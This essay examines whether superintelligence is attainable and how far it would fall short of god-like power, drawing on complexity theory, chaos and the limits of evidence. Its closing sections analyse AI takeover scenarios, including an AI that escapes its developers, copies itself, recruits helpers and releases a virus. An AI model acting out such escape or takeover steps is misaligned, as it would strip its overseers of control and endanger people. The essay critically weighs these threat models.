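A result from 2026 is an example of both a machine finding a better method and a limit that no mind can pass. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs fewer. If we cut each matrix into four blocks, the usual method multiplies eight pairs of blocks, but Strassen's needs only seven multiplications. If we repeat this inside each block, the work grows sevenfold instead of eightfold each time n doubles, or roughly as n²·⁸¹.

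Researchers kept trying to reduce the exponent, and brought it to about 2.376 by 1990 and about 2.371 by 2024. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many expected the true value to be 2.

On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that matrix multiplication exponents as close as we like to 9/4, or 2.25, are achievable. The proof belongs to a collection of results on which an unreleased model did most of the work. According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the results OpenAI selected took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute each. The model lowered the exponent by about 25 times as much as people had in more than thirty years.

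As with local smoothing, people could follow the result once they had it. By the end of October, Pass (2026) had published an independent proof in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* that, unlike OpenAI's, constructs the algorithm explicitly.

OpenAI then proved that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes this second proof, which the company released on 24 November with a version of the main result in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof supposes that some method does beat 9/4. Someone could then use it to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method exists.

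So doubling n will in the long run multiply a machine's work by at least 4.76, however intelligent the machine is. But better hardware still helps. With a method that reaches this limit, a computer a million times faster could multiply matrices with about 464 times as many rows, compared with 100 times as many under the usual method.

The usual method is also far from this limit. For tables with 1,000 rows, it uses a billion multiplications, while the theorem requires at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions. Nobody knows how much of that gap a practical method could close. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that it would be useless on any table people have. Maier likewise notes that the result will not change practical computing.

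### When hardness narrows a lead

Computational hardness protects a weaker party best in cryptography. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. A computer a million times faster would still need eleven million years, and the defender could cancel the speedup by making the key 20 bits longer. Approximation doesn't help, because a nearly correct key is useless. Typical cases are also hard because, as Fortnow explains, cryptographers choose problems for their difficulty. But this protection works only against faster searching. Nobody has proved that these ciphers are hard to break, so a better mathematician might find a weakness in one.

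Few of the tasks that matter to people are like this. Doctors, engineers and planners do their jobs reasonably well with slow brains, so doing them reasonably well can't require an enormous search. Doing them better than humans do may be much harder, but the room for improvement varies from task to task. The existing tour of 1.9 million cities, for example, is already within about 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, so no superintelligence could shorten it by more than that.

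Drug design probably leaves much more room for a stronger mind to do better. By a common estimate, about 10⁶⁰ small molecules might work as drugs, so a laboratory that tested them a million times faster would still cover almost none of them. Chemists make progress because similar molecules often behave similarly, which lets them ignore most of the possibilities. A machine that was better at recognising these patterns could rule out far more molecules than one that only tested them faster.

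## Can people find and build a superior program, even if one exists?

In the lost-program world, a superior program exists but nobody ever finds it. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) argued that we probably live in such a world. His essay, *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in Turing's Library"), reviews Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and accepts much more of the case for superintelligence than most critics do.

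### The Library of Turing

Husfeldt takes his main image from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. Nearly all the books are gibberish, but one is *Hamlet*, and a million others are *Hamlet* with a single misprint. Husfeldt's version, the Library of Turing, contains every possible computer program. One program prints a greeting. Another answers every question as Einstein would have, since Husfeldt grants that a program could do whatever a brain does. He also expects the library to contain a mind far superior to any human's, because he thinks it would be smug to suppose that evolution had already built the best possible problem solver. He calls this program the monster, and he doubts that we will ever find it.

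Husfeldt's greeting program, written in Lisp, is 23 characters long. If each character can be any of 128 symbols, there are 128²³, or about 3 × 10⁴⁸, such strings. He calculated that a computer testing a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished those of 13 characters. A superintelligent program would presumably be far longer, so he concluded that someone can accept a computational view of the mind and still be indifferent to the prospects of AI.

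Husfeldt knew that there are better ways to search for a superintelligence than testing random strings. Evolution found the human brain through many small improvements, so there must be a path through the library where each step is a little better than the last. He called this path a gradient, but said that we don't know how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. AI researchers were then turning from symbolic reasoning to machine learning, which he considered an unlikely route to superintelligence.

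The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, replied that the library must have a lot of structure, since otherwise nobody could write useful programs. He compared it with a library of all possible DNA sequences, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett had described in 1995. Sequences that produce a living thing are a minute fraction of that library, yet evolution found many of them by altering existing ones. Programmers can also make small changes to existing programs, and unlike evolution they can use their understanding to make large jumps.

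### Following a gradient

Even a little information about partial success makes a search much easier. Suppose that after each attempt at the greeting program, we learn how many characters are right. We can then settle one position at a time, trying at most 128 symbols in each, which takes no more than 23 × 128 = 2,944 attempts instead of 3 × 10⁴⁸. We seldom get such feedback from ordinary code. A program with one wrong character often crashes, and we may learn little from the crash about how good the rest of the program is.

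Training a neural network follows the kind of gradient that Husfeldt said we didn't know how to follow. A small change to one of the network's stored numbers usually causes a small change in its error, so engineers can tell whether they are getting closer. Testing a billion numbers separately would take about a billion runs of the network, but a procedure called backpropagation works out which way to adjust all of them with about as much computation as three runs. Training repeats this procedure many times.

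In 2015 Husfeldt could reasonably write that no technique came close to even a fool's intelligence. His examples of advanced systems were Apple's Siri and IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz. Since then, trained networks have beaten the best Go players and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Training networks, the route Husfeldt considered unlikely, has gone further than any other. It could still stall before reaching superintelligence, but it is no longer plausible that researchers have no usable gradient at all. Husfeldt admitted that he might be wrong, and that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't define.

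Häggström also questioned Husfeldt's remark about brain emulation. Bostrom had written that once researchers can emulate small pieces of brain tissue automatically, the rest is a matter of scaling up, and Husfeldt answered that for him scaling *is* the problem. Häggström saw no reason why the work should grow exponentially with the size of the brain. A commenter on his post, evidently Husfeldt, agreed that he had not claimed exponential growth, but supposed that the work might grow as the square of the number of neurons. A billion neurons would then need 10¹⁸ operations for each step, and 100 steps a second would take 100 billion ordinary computers. Another reader pointed out that a neuron has only about a thousand connections. That reduces the work a million-fold, to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is less than a single modern AI chip can perform.

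### A proof that human-like minds are unlearnable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more formal argument against attainability. It accepts for the sake of argument that cognition is computation, but claims to prove that building a human-like mind is still intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast that nobody could ever supply it.

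They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to learn a program from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her conditions are much better than any real engineer's:

- Her examples contain no errors or bias, and she can draw as many as she has time for.
- She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has yet invented.
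- A program that does what she wants definitely exists, and it runs quickly.
- Her program only has to do slightly better than chance, and her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

In symbols, she must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The left side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour in Bₛ. The fraction on the right is the probability of picking one by chance, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 ÷ nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, so a random pick is human-like 1 per cent of the time. If n is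 100 and d is 2, the margin is 1 in 10,000, and the program has to pick a human-like behaviour only 1.01 per cent of the time.

The proof shows that if Ingenia had a fast method, someone could use it to solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. This problem supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to determine which is true. The argument then goes as follows:

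1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program to find.
5. So Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

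Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". It may look human in casual tests, but it will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and rigorous testing will reveal this. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind one ability at a time, because combining the abilities would also be intractable.

### Which behaviour does the proof cover?

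Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a problem in the second step. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, but the proof gives it the strings and labels of an arbitrary problem. A method could be excellent at learning what people do and still be useless on strings unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that an efficient program could produce, and computer scientists had known something similar since the 1980s.

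If the proof established its headline claim, it would also rule out things people have already done. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so they could equally be photographs with labels. The same reasoning would then show that no one can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, but researchers did this in 2012. It would also show that no one can train a program even to tell dark pictures from light ones.

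The proof covers only examples that a computer could generate efficiently. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but it still allows patterns that no human would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves, and a learner can use that regularity.

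Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the outputs of unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this. If the learner's examples include this written working, its task may become much easier. If they leave it out, the task may be impossible but uninteresting, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key, which nobody can learn to do and an AI doesn't need to.

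*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article that relies on the proof, repeats that learning human-level cognition is intractable but doesn't answer this objection. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that such learning is feasible. A correct proof in either direction would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

Children give us good reason to doubt that anyone will find a correct proof of impossibility. A child learns to talk and act as people do within a few years. Evolution has given the child's brain a useful starting point, but Ingenia's method could include one too. Children show that some learners can handle human-level complexity, although this doesn't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n.

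Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform them. Chess programs win partly because they choose many moves that no human would consider.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from our own existence. Suppose that no physical process can produce language users without an intractable amount of work. The Earth is a physical system and it produced us, so either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt the standard view that P does not equal NP. These aren't the only options, because P versus NP is about how work grows as problems get larger without limit, and the Earth solved one problem of one size. We would also find that intelligence had evolved here however unlikely that was. Still, the most natural explanation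 of our existence is that this particular problem was never as hard as the worst cases in its class.

### Extendible methods

The attainability premise requires that designers can reach human-level intelligence and then go beyond it. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to produce a genius.

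Brain emulation may have the same limitation, since greater accuracy only brings an emulation closer to the original brain. Chalmers suggests that emulations could still help indirectly, because researchers could study them to learn how thinking works or have many fast ones work on designing a different kind of AI. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, agrees that the first emulations might improve rapidly, for instance when engineers simplify their neurons to make them run faster. But he sees no reason to expect such easy gains to continue until superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom himself expects them to run out.

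Machine learning is extendible because engineers can enlarge the network, give it more or better data, train it for longer or improve the training procedure. A network trained to imitate human writing may level off near the human level, as an emulation would, but engineers can also reward a network for results. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go without human games to imitate. Machine learning is hardest to extend where nobody can reliably score the results.

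### Proportionality and diminishing returns

Chalmers's argument that AI+ leads to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. His evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important.

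Thorstad makes two good objections. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also depends on equating intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer.

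Thorstad then argues that research usually gets harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of that period each doubling required eighteen times as much research as it had at the start.

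These figures also show that a field can make enormous progress despite diminishing returns. By Thorstad's own count, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. The industry did this by increasing its research effort about as fast as the problems got harder. Machines that do research could increase the effort again, since operators can copy them, although the copies need chips and electricity.

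Thorstad replies that adding hardware increases intelligence surprisingly little. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. In chess and Go, linear gains were still enough for programs to surpass every human player. These gains are linear partly because of how the ratings work. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in that ratio.

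How much diminishing returns matter depends on how quickly they set in. Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the machines do all the work themselves, so effort is proportional to their intelligence, I. Suppose also that intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 unit a year.

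| Recalcitrance | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1 ÷ I | 11 months | just under a year |
| stays constant | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| grows as I | 9 years | 99 years |
| grows as I² | 49.5 years | 5,000 years |

In the top row, intelligence would become infinite after exactly a year. Bostrom uses an assumption like this for his most dramatic scenario. He supports it by supposing that computing power doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant. Growth is slower in the lower rows but continues in all of them. If recalcitrance grows as I², a system that scores 10 is attainable within a working lifetime, but one that scores 100 would take a civilisation millennia of sustained effort.

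The table's units are arbitrary, so it can't show which score would count as superintelligence. But it does show why Thorstad's case is much stronger against an intelligence explosion, which is his target, than against the attainability premise. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. That is too slow for the explosion Bostrom describes, but well within a realistic time. Thorstad also grants that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. The most important question for attainability is therefore how far beyond current knowledge research must go to reach superintelligence.

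### AI systems that do AI research

When Chalmers and Thorstad were writing, no machine could do much AI research, so both had to reason from other fields. The more recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's model found a better method for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, but the method is useless for matrices of any practical size. In Epoch AI's tests, which included planning research projects and analysing data, even the best models fell short of the standard for human staff.

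The tasks that machines can't do limit how much they speed up research. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and one-tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. If machines instantly did half of a researcher's work and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be only twice as fast, and slower than that if someone had to check the machines' output. But the last improvements are the most valuable, because increasing the share that can become faster from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the limit from ten times to a hundred.

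Experiments are an obvious bottleneck. In AI research they use a lot of computing power, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the results, but a better thinker may need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, carried them out. On each task, the study compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

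Choosing experiments well therefore helps a laboratory whose progress depends on them in the same way that more chips would. It can't remove the bottleneck entirely, because answering any question requires some minimum of evidence. Someone also has to choose which questions to ask, and models may be weak at this, since Epoch AI found that they tend to reuse existing ideas.

So we still don't know whether more capable systems are proportionately better at designing their successors, as Chalmers's argument requires. People can build a superior program even if they aren't, because people can keep making the improvements themselves. The recent gains in mathematics and freelance work make it hard to believe that designers have already run out of workable improvements, as they have in the lost-program world. Thorstad could fairly say, though, that a few good years don't show how long the improvements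 will last.

### Would it be worth the cost?

Dennett accepted that human-like artificial minds are possible in principle but thought they weren't worth building. In his essay *What Can We Do?* (2019), he argued that they would cost too much and give us nothing we really need. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, he thought, and we should build intelligent tools instead of artificial colleagues.

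The cost would count against attainability only if it were more than the whole world could pay. Dennett's claim that we don't need such machines describes a lack of motivation, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters. If Dennett is right, superintelligence is less likely but no less attainable.

It also applies mainly to machines that resemble people. A system that greatly outperformed the best humans at medicine, engineering and mathematics would be a superintelligence even if it were a tool with no experiences or ambitions. Many people would pay for such a tool, since they already pay for far less capable systems.

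## How far would a superintelligence fall short of god-like power?

A superintelligence would fall far short of god-like power. The headroom premise is that human ability lies well below the highest possible level. People can't see the future or achieve whatever they like, so a machine could be far more capable than us and still be unable to do either, and the other premises don't imply that it would have these powers.

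In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could analyse all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, past or future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, connect this idea with the expectation that a superintelligence would vastly outperform us at virtually everything. They reply that it could do little better than people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly or because nothing could do them well.

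### Problems that no program can solve

Computationalism implies one of the limits. If a superintelligence's thinking is computation, the superintelligence is a program, and no program can solve the halting problem. Extra speed and memory don't help, because for any proposed solver, the proof constructs a program that does the opposite of what the solver predicts.

Setting a time limit makes the problem solvable but not necessarily easy. A machine can find out whether a program stops within a trillion steps by running it for that long. A version of the same proof shows that no general method gets the answer much sooner. So a mind can't always predict what a program will do before the program does it, and the same is true of predicting another machine as fast as itself.

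These results rule out a single method that works for every program, but a machine could still find the answer for a great many particular programs. It is easy to see, for example, that a program for adding up a column of figures will stop. A machine could also write its own programs in a form that is easy to check.

### Games with a ceiling

In noughts and crosses, people have already reached the highest possible level. Suppose a child's opponent opens in the centre and the child takes a corner. On each later turn, the child completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks any line the opponent is about to complete, and otherwise takes a free corner. Similar rules cover the other openings, and even a superintelligence could never beat a child who follows them.

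Chance can also limit what intelligence can achieve. A weak player who rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors will win, lose and draw equally often in the long run against any opponent, even an infinitely clever one.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts noughts and crosses, which humans can play perfectly, with chess, which machines already play far better than we do. Its third example is pinball, which is too unpredictable for any player to plan far ahead.

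### How chaos limits prediction

The reason is easiest to see on a simplified table without friction, which AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyses. The ball bounces between round bumpers of radius R, a distance L apart. If its path is off by a tiny distance e, it hits the curved bumper at a slightly different point and leaves at a slightly different angle. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next bumper, the error has grown to at least

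(2L ÷ R) × e.

If R is 2 centimetres and L is 5, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres

after 12 bounces. That is 2.4 centimetres, enough for the ball to miss a bumper that it should have hit in the centre. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

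Greater precision helps little. A player who could place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Atomic precision, which is 10,000 times finer, would only double that number.

Physicists call systems like this chaotic, and the weather is the best-known example. If errors double every d days, a forecast remains useful for about

d × log₂(E ÷ e) days,

where e is the error at the start and E is the error at which the forecast is no better than the average for the season. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in AI weather models double about every 1.5 to 2.3 days. Suppose that d is 2 and that the starting error is 1/32 of E. The error reaches E after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Halving the starting error adds two more.

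The atmosphere may be harder to predict than this formula implies, because very small errors can grow faster than large ones. An error about a gust soon becomes an error about a cloud, and later about a whole storm. If so, each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less time than the one before. The last column below shows the case where each halving of the error adds half as much time as the previous halving.

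| Starting error | Useful forecast if errors always double in two days | Useful forecast if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1/2 | 12 days | 12 days |
| 1/4 | 14 days | 13 days |
| About 1/1,000 | 30 days | just under 14 days |
| About 1/1,000,000 | 50 days | just under 14 days |

In the middle column, a superintelligence with perfect software and instruments a million times better could predict 50 days ahead, but in the last column it could not predict more than 14 days ahead whatever it did.

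### Where is the limit for the weather?

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of useful weather forecasting at about two weeks, a figure that goes back to a 1966 study. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For dates throughout 2020, they repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the recorded weather. These adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and in the longest experiments the forecasts remained useful for about 27 days.

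No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected GraphCast's mistakes rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting conditions into a different model, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the limit is exactly two weeks, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

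Researchers once estimated that predicting the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data, which suggested it was impossible, but current AI models learned to do it from about 40 years of data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difference. The models learn from coarse snapshots of the atmosphere, often 6 to 24 hours apart, and pick up the average effect of small, fast motions on the larger weather without tracking those motions, whose errors grow fastest. In one family of models, the version that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that advances an hour at a time.

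The old estimate also assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what followed. Chaos does limit forecasts, but people can badly misjudge how close they are to the limit. Sotala points out more generally that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are anywhere near them.

### Hurricanes in 2026

A predictor can be better than earlier ones and still be limited, as Google DeepMind's weather forecasts show. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Improvements of this size used to take about a decade.

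The model also did better than human experts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to early September, its five-day predictions of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30 per cent. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

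The AI model only kept pace with the official forecasts in predicting the strength of storms. It could also be erratic. Before Hurricane Lowell brushed past Hawaii, the model's predicted track jumped about from one run to the next, while the human forecasters moved theirs steadily in the right direction. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that specialists still have to judge which models best fit a given storm (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

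DeepMind now produces 1,000 possible scenarios for each cyclone because no single prediction would be reliable enough. One extra day of warning is a limited gain, though it can save many lives.

### Acting without predicting

Chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict more than what it could achieve. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps where they know what it will do. People deal with hurricanes mostly by building strong houses and moving out of the way, neither of which requires a forecast for next year. As a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out, a capable system asked for a plan would produce one that doesn't rely on predicting unpredictable events.

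Sometimes a machine could remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* notes that rapid vibration can hold it steady and upright.

The same essay objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If the world were too chaotic for superhuman planning, it is hard to see how human planning could work as well as it does. Chaos would keep machines near our level only if people had already learned to predict almost everything predictable, and they had not done so in hurricane forecasting, at least.

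### What could a machine learn from a falling apple?

A mind may also lack the evidence it needs. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humans with an average IQ of 140 notice that the stars have begun to flicker in a pattern. The flickering carries messages of about four million bits each, one every ten years. After a few messages, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe they come from, which has five dimensions of space.

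Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that limited data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits can single out at most one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. But this limit is very generous, because a few frames of video contain millions of bits, and a few thousand are probably enough to write down the equations of general relativity.

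However, the bits have to be relevant to the question. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on Einstein's theory against Newton's after watching the video are

the odds beforehand × (probability of the video if Einstein is right ÷ probability of the video if Newton is right).

When an apple falls one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, perhaps a millionth of the width of a pixel. The fraction in brackets is therefore almost exactly 1, so the odds are almost unchanged after three frames, or even three thousand.

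titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argues that the machine couldn't even establish Newton's theory. Newton said that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, each moves about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure this attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

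The machine would also have simpler explanations to choose from, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and from the slight bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, so a machine that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

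A thought similar to the spaceship example led Einstein to general relativity. He noticed that someone in a closed, accelerating box would feel just as if gravity were pulling them down. A brilliant mind might have the same idea while watching an apple fall, as Yudkowsky supposes. But the idea starts from the two situations looking the same, so watching the apple can't show whether it is falling under gravity or inside an accelerating spaceship.

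Yudkowsky and titotal therefore disagree less than they appear to. Yudkowsky says that the machine would *think of* the theory, and titotal denies that it would have good grounds to *believe* it. The machine would need to know which theory is right to design a satellite navigation system, because such a system has to correct its clocks for relativity. titotal adds that any real system would have more information than this one. For example, a machine that could read every physics paper would already know about Mercury's orbit.

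### Experiments take time

If the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet, someone has to produce it. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking. Researchers have to experiment on living cells, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the cells' metabolism. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, so researchers still have to check them against reality.

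Kelly is right about this, but he goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Existing data can support discoveries that everyone has missed. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it.

Intelligence can also greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain parasite, and that each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 85 years. A cleverer researcher numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests run at the same time, and the pattern of successes spells out the number of the right compound. (This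 assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another.)

So better thinking has reduced 85 years to one month. It can't shorten that month, because the parasites take that long to die. A superintelligence might make medical research much faster, but it couldn't find out in an afternoon whether a new drug is safe to take for twenty years.

A superintelligence would still face NP-hard problems and the physical limits that Lloyd calculated for computers. It would also need time, energy and materials to act on the world. Its messages to Mars, like ours, would take at least three minutes to arrive, because no signal travels faster than light.

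### How much power does a takeover require?

According to the best-known arguments for catastrophic risk, a superintelligence might take control of the world and use it for its own purposes. Anyone making these arguments must give reasons to think that it would want to do this and that it would be able to. Critics often reply to the second claim by pointing out that no machine could be a god, so it matters how capable a superintelligence would have to be for the arguments to work.

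The argument in Bostrom's book requires a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead over all rivals large enough to dominate the world. This advantage is measured against rivals, so it doesn't require god-like power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument using chess. Someone who plays against a top program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win, and the program can do so without seeing the future.

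History provides some support for this. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, although he knew little about the country and couldn't foresee what would happen. But he was also lucky that civil war and probably disease had already weakened the empire, and he later relied heavily on local allies.

The chess comparison leaves out differences in starting resources. Both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a machine in a data centre starts without hands, and people control its electricity. The best chess program would lose to a decent amateur if it began with only its king and pawns. Whether a machine could win depends on the resources it starts with or could acquire, as well as on its intelligence.

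Some takeover stories do depend on feats that the limits in this section make doubtful. In *That Alien Message*, humans live in a computer simulation and think vastly faster than the aliens who run it. They learn the aliens' physics mainly from published papers, order proteins by post, and persuade someone to mix the vials. The proteins assemble themselves into tiny machines that build better machines, and the aliens lose control within three of their own days. Bostrom's book includes a similar scenario, set on Earth.

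It is doubtful that an entirely new technology would work the first time. Thinking can replace some experiments. For example, AI programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins without anyone measuring them. But these programs learned from a very large collection of shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century, and no comparable collection exists for self-building machines. A superintelligence might still develop such machines by trial and error, but this would take longer and be harder to hide.

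Chaos also makes some plans impossible for any intelligence, because small uncertainties would swamp them. In an example from AI Impacts, a machine says something that slightly changes your tone of voice, which affects the next person you meet, and so on through a long chain of events until the machine has the factories it wants. AI Impacts also argues that a machine couldn't manipulate people by simulating their brains in detail, since chaos among neurons can make a simulation diverge from the original in less than a second. However, fraudsters manipulate people without simulating them, by using tricks that work on many people and moving on when one fails.

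Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more ordinary story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developers, runs copies of itself, obtains money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered virus. Criminals, companies or governments can already do most of these things, so they are possible within the limits. The virus is the most questionable step, because designing one reliably would probably require laboratory tests, though Sable could get people to carry them out.

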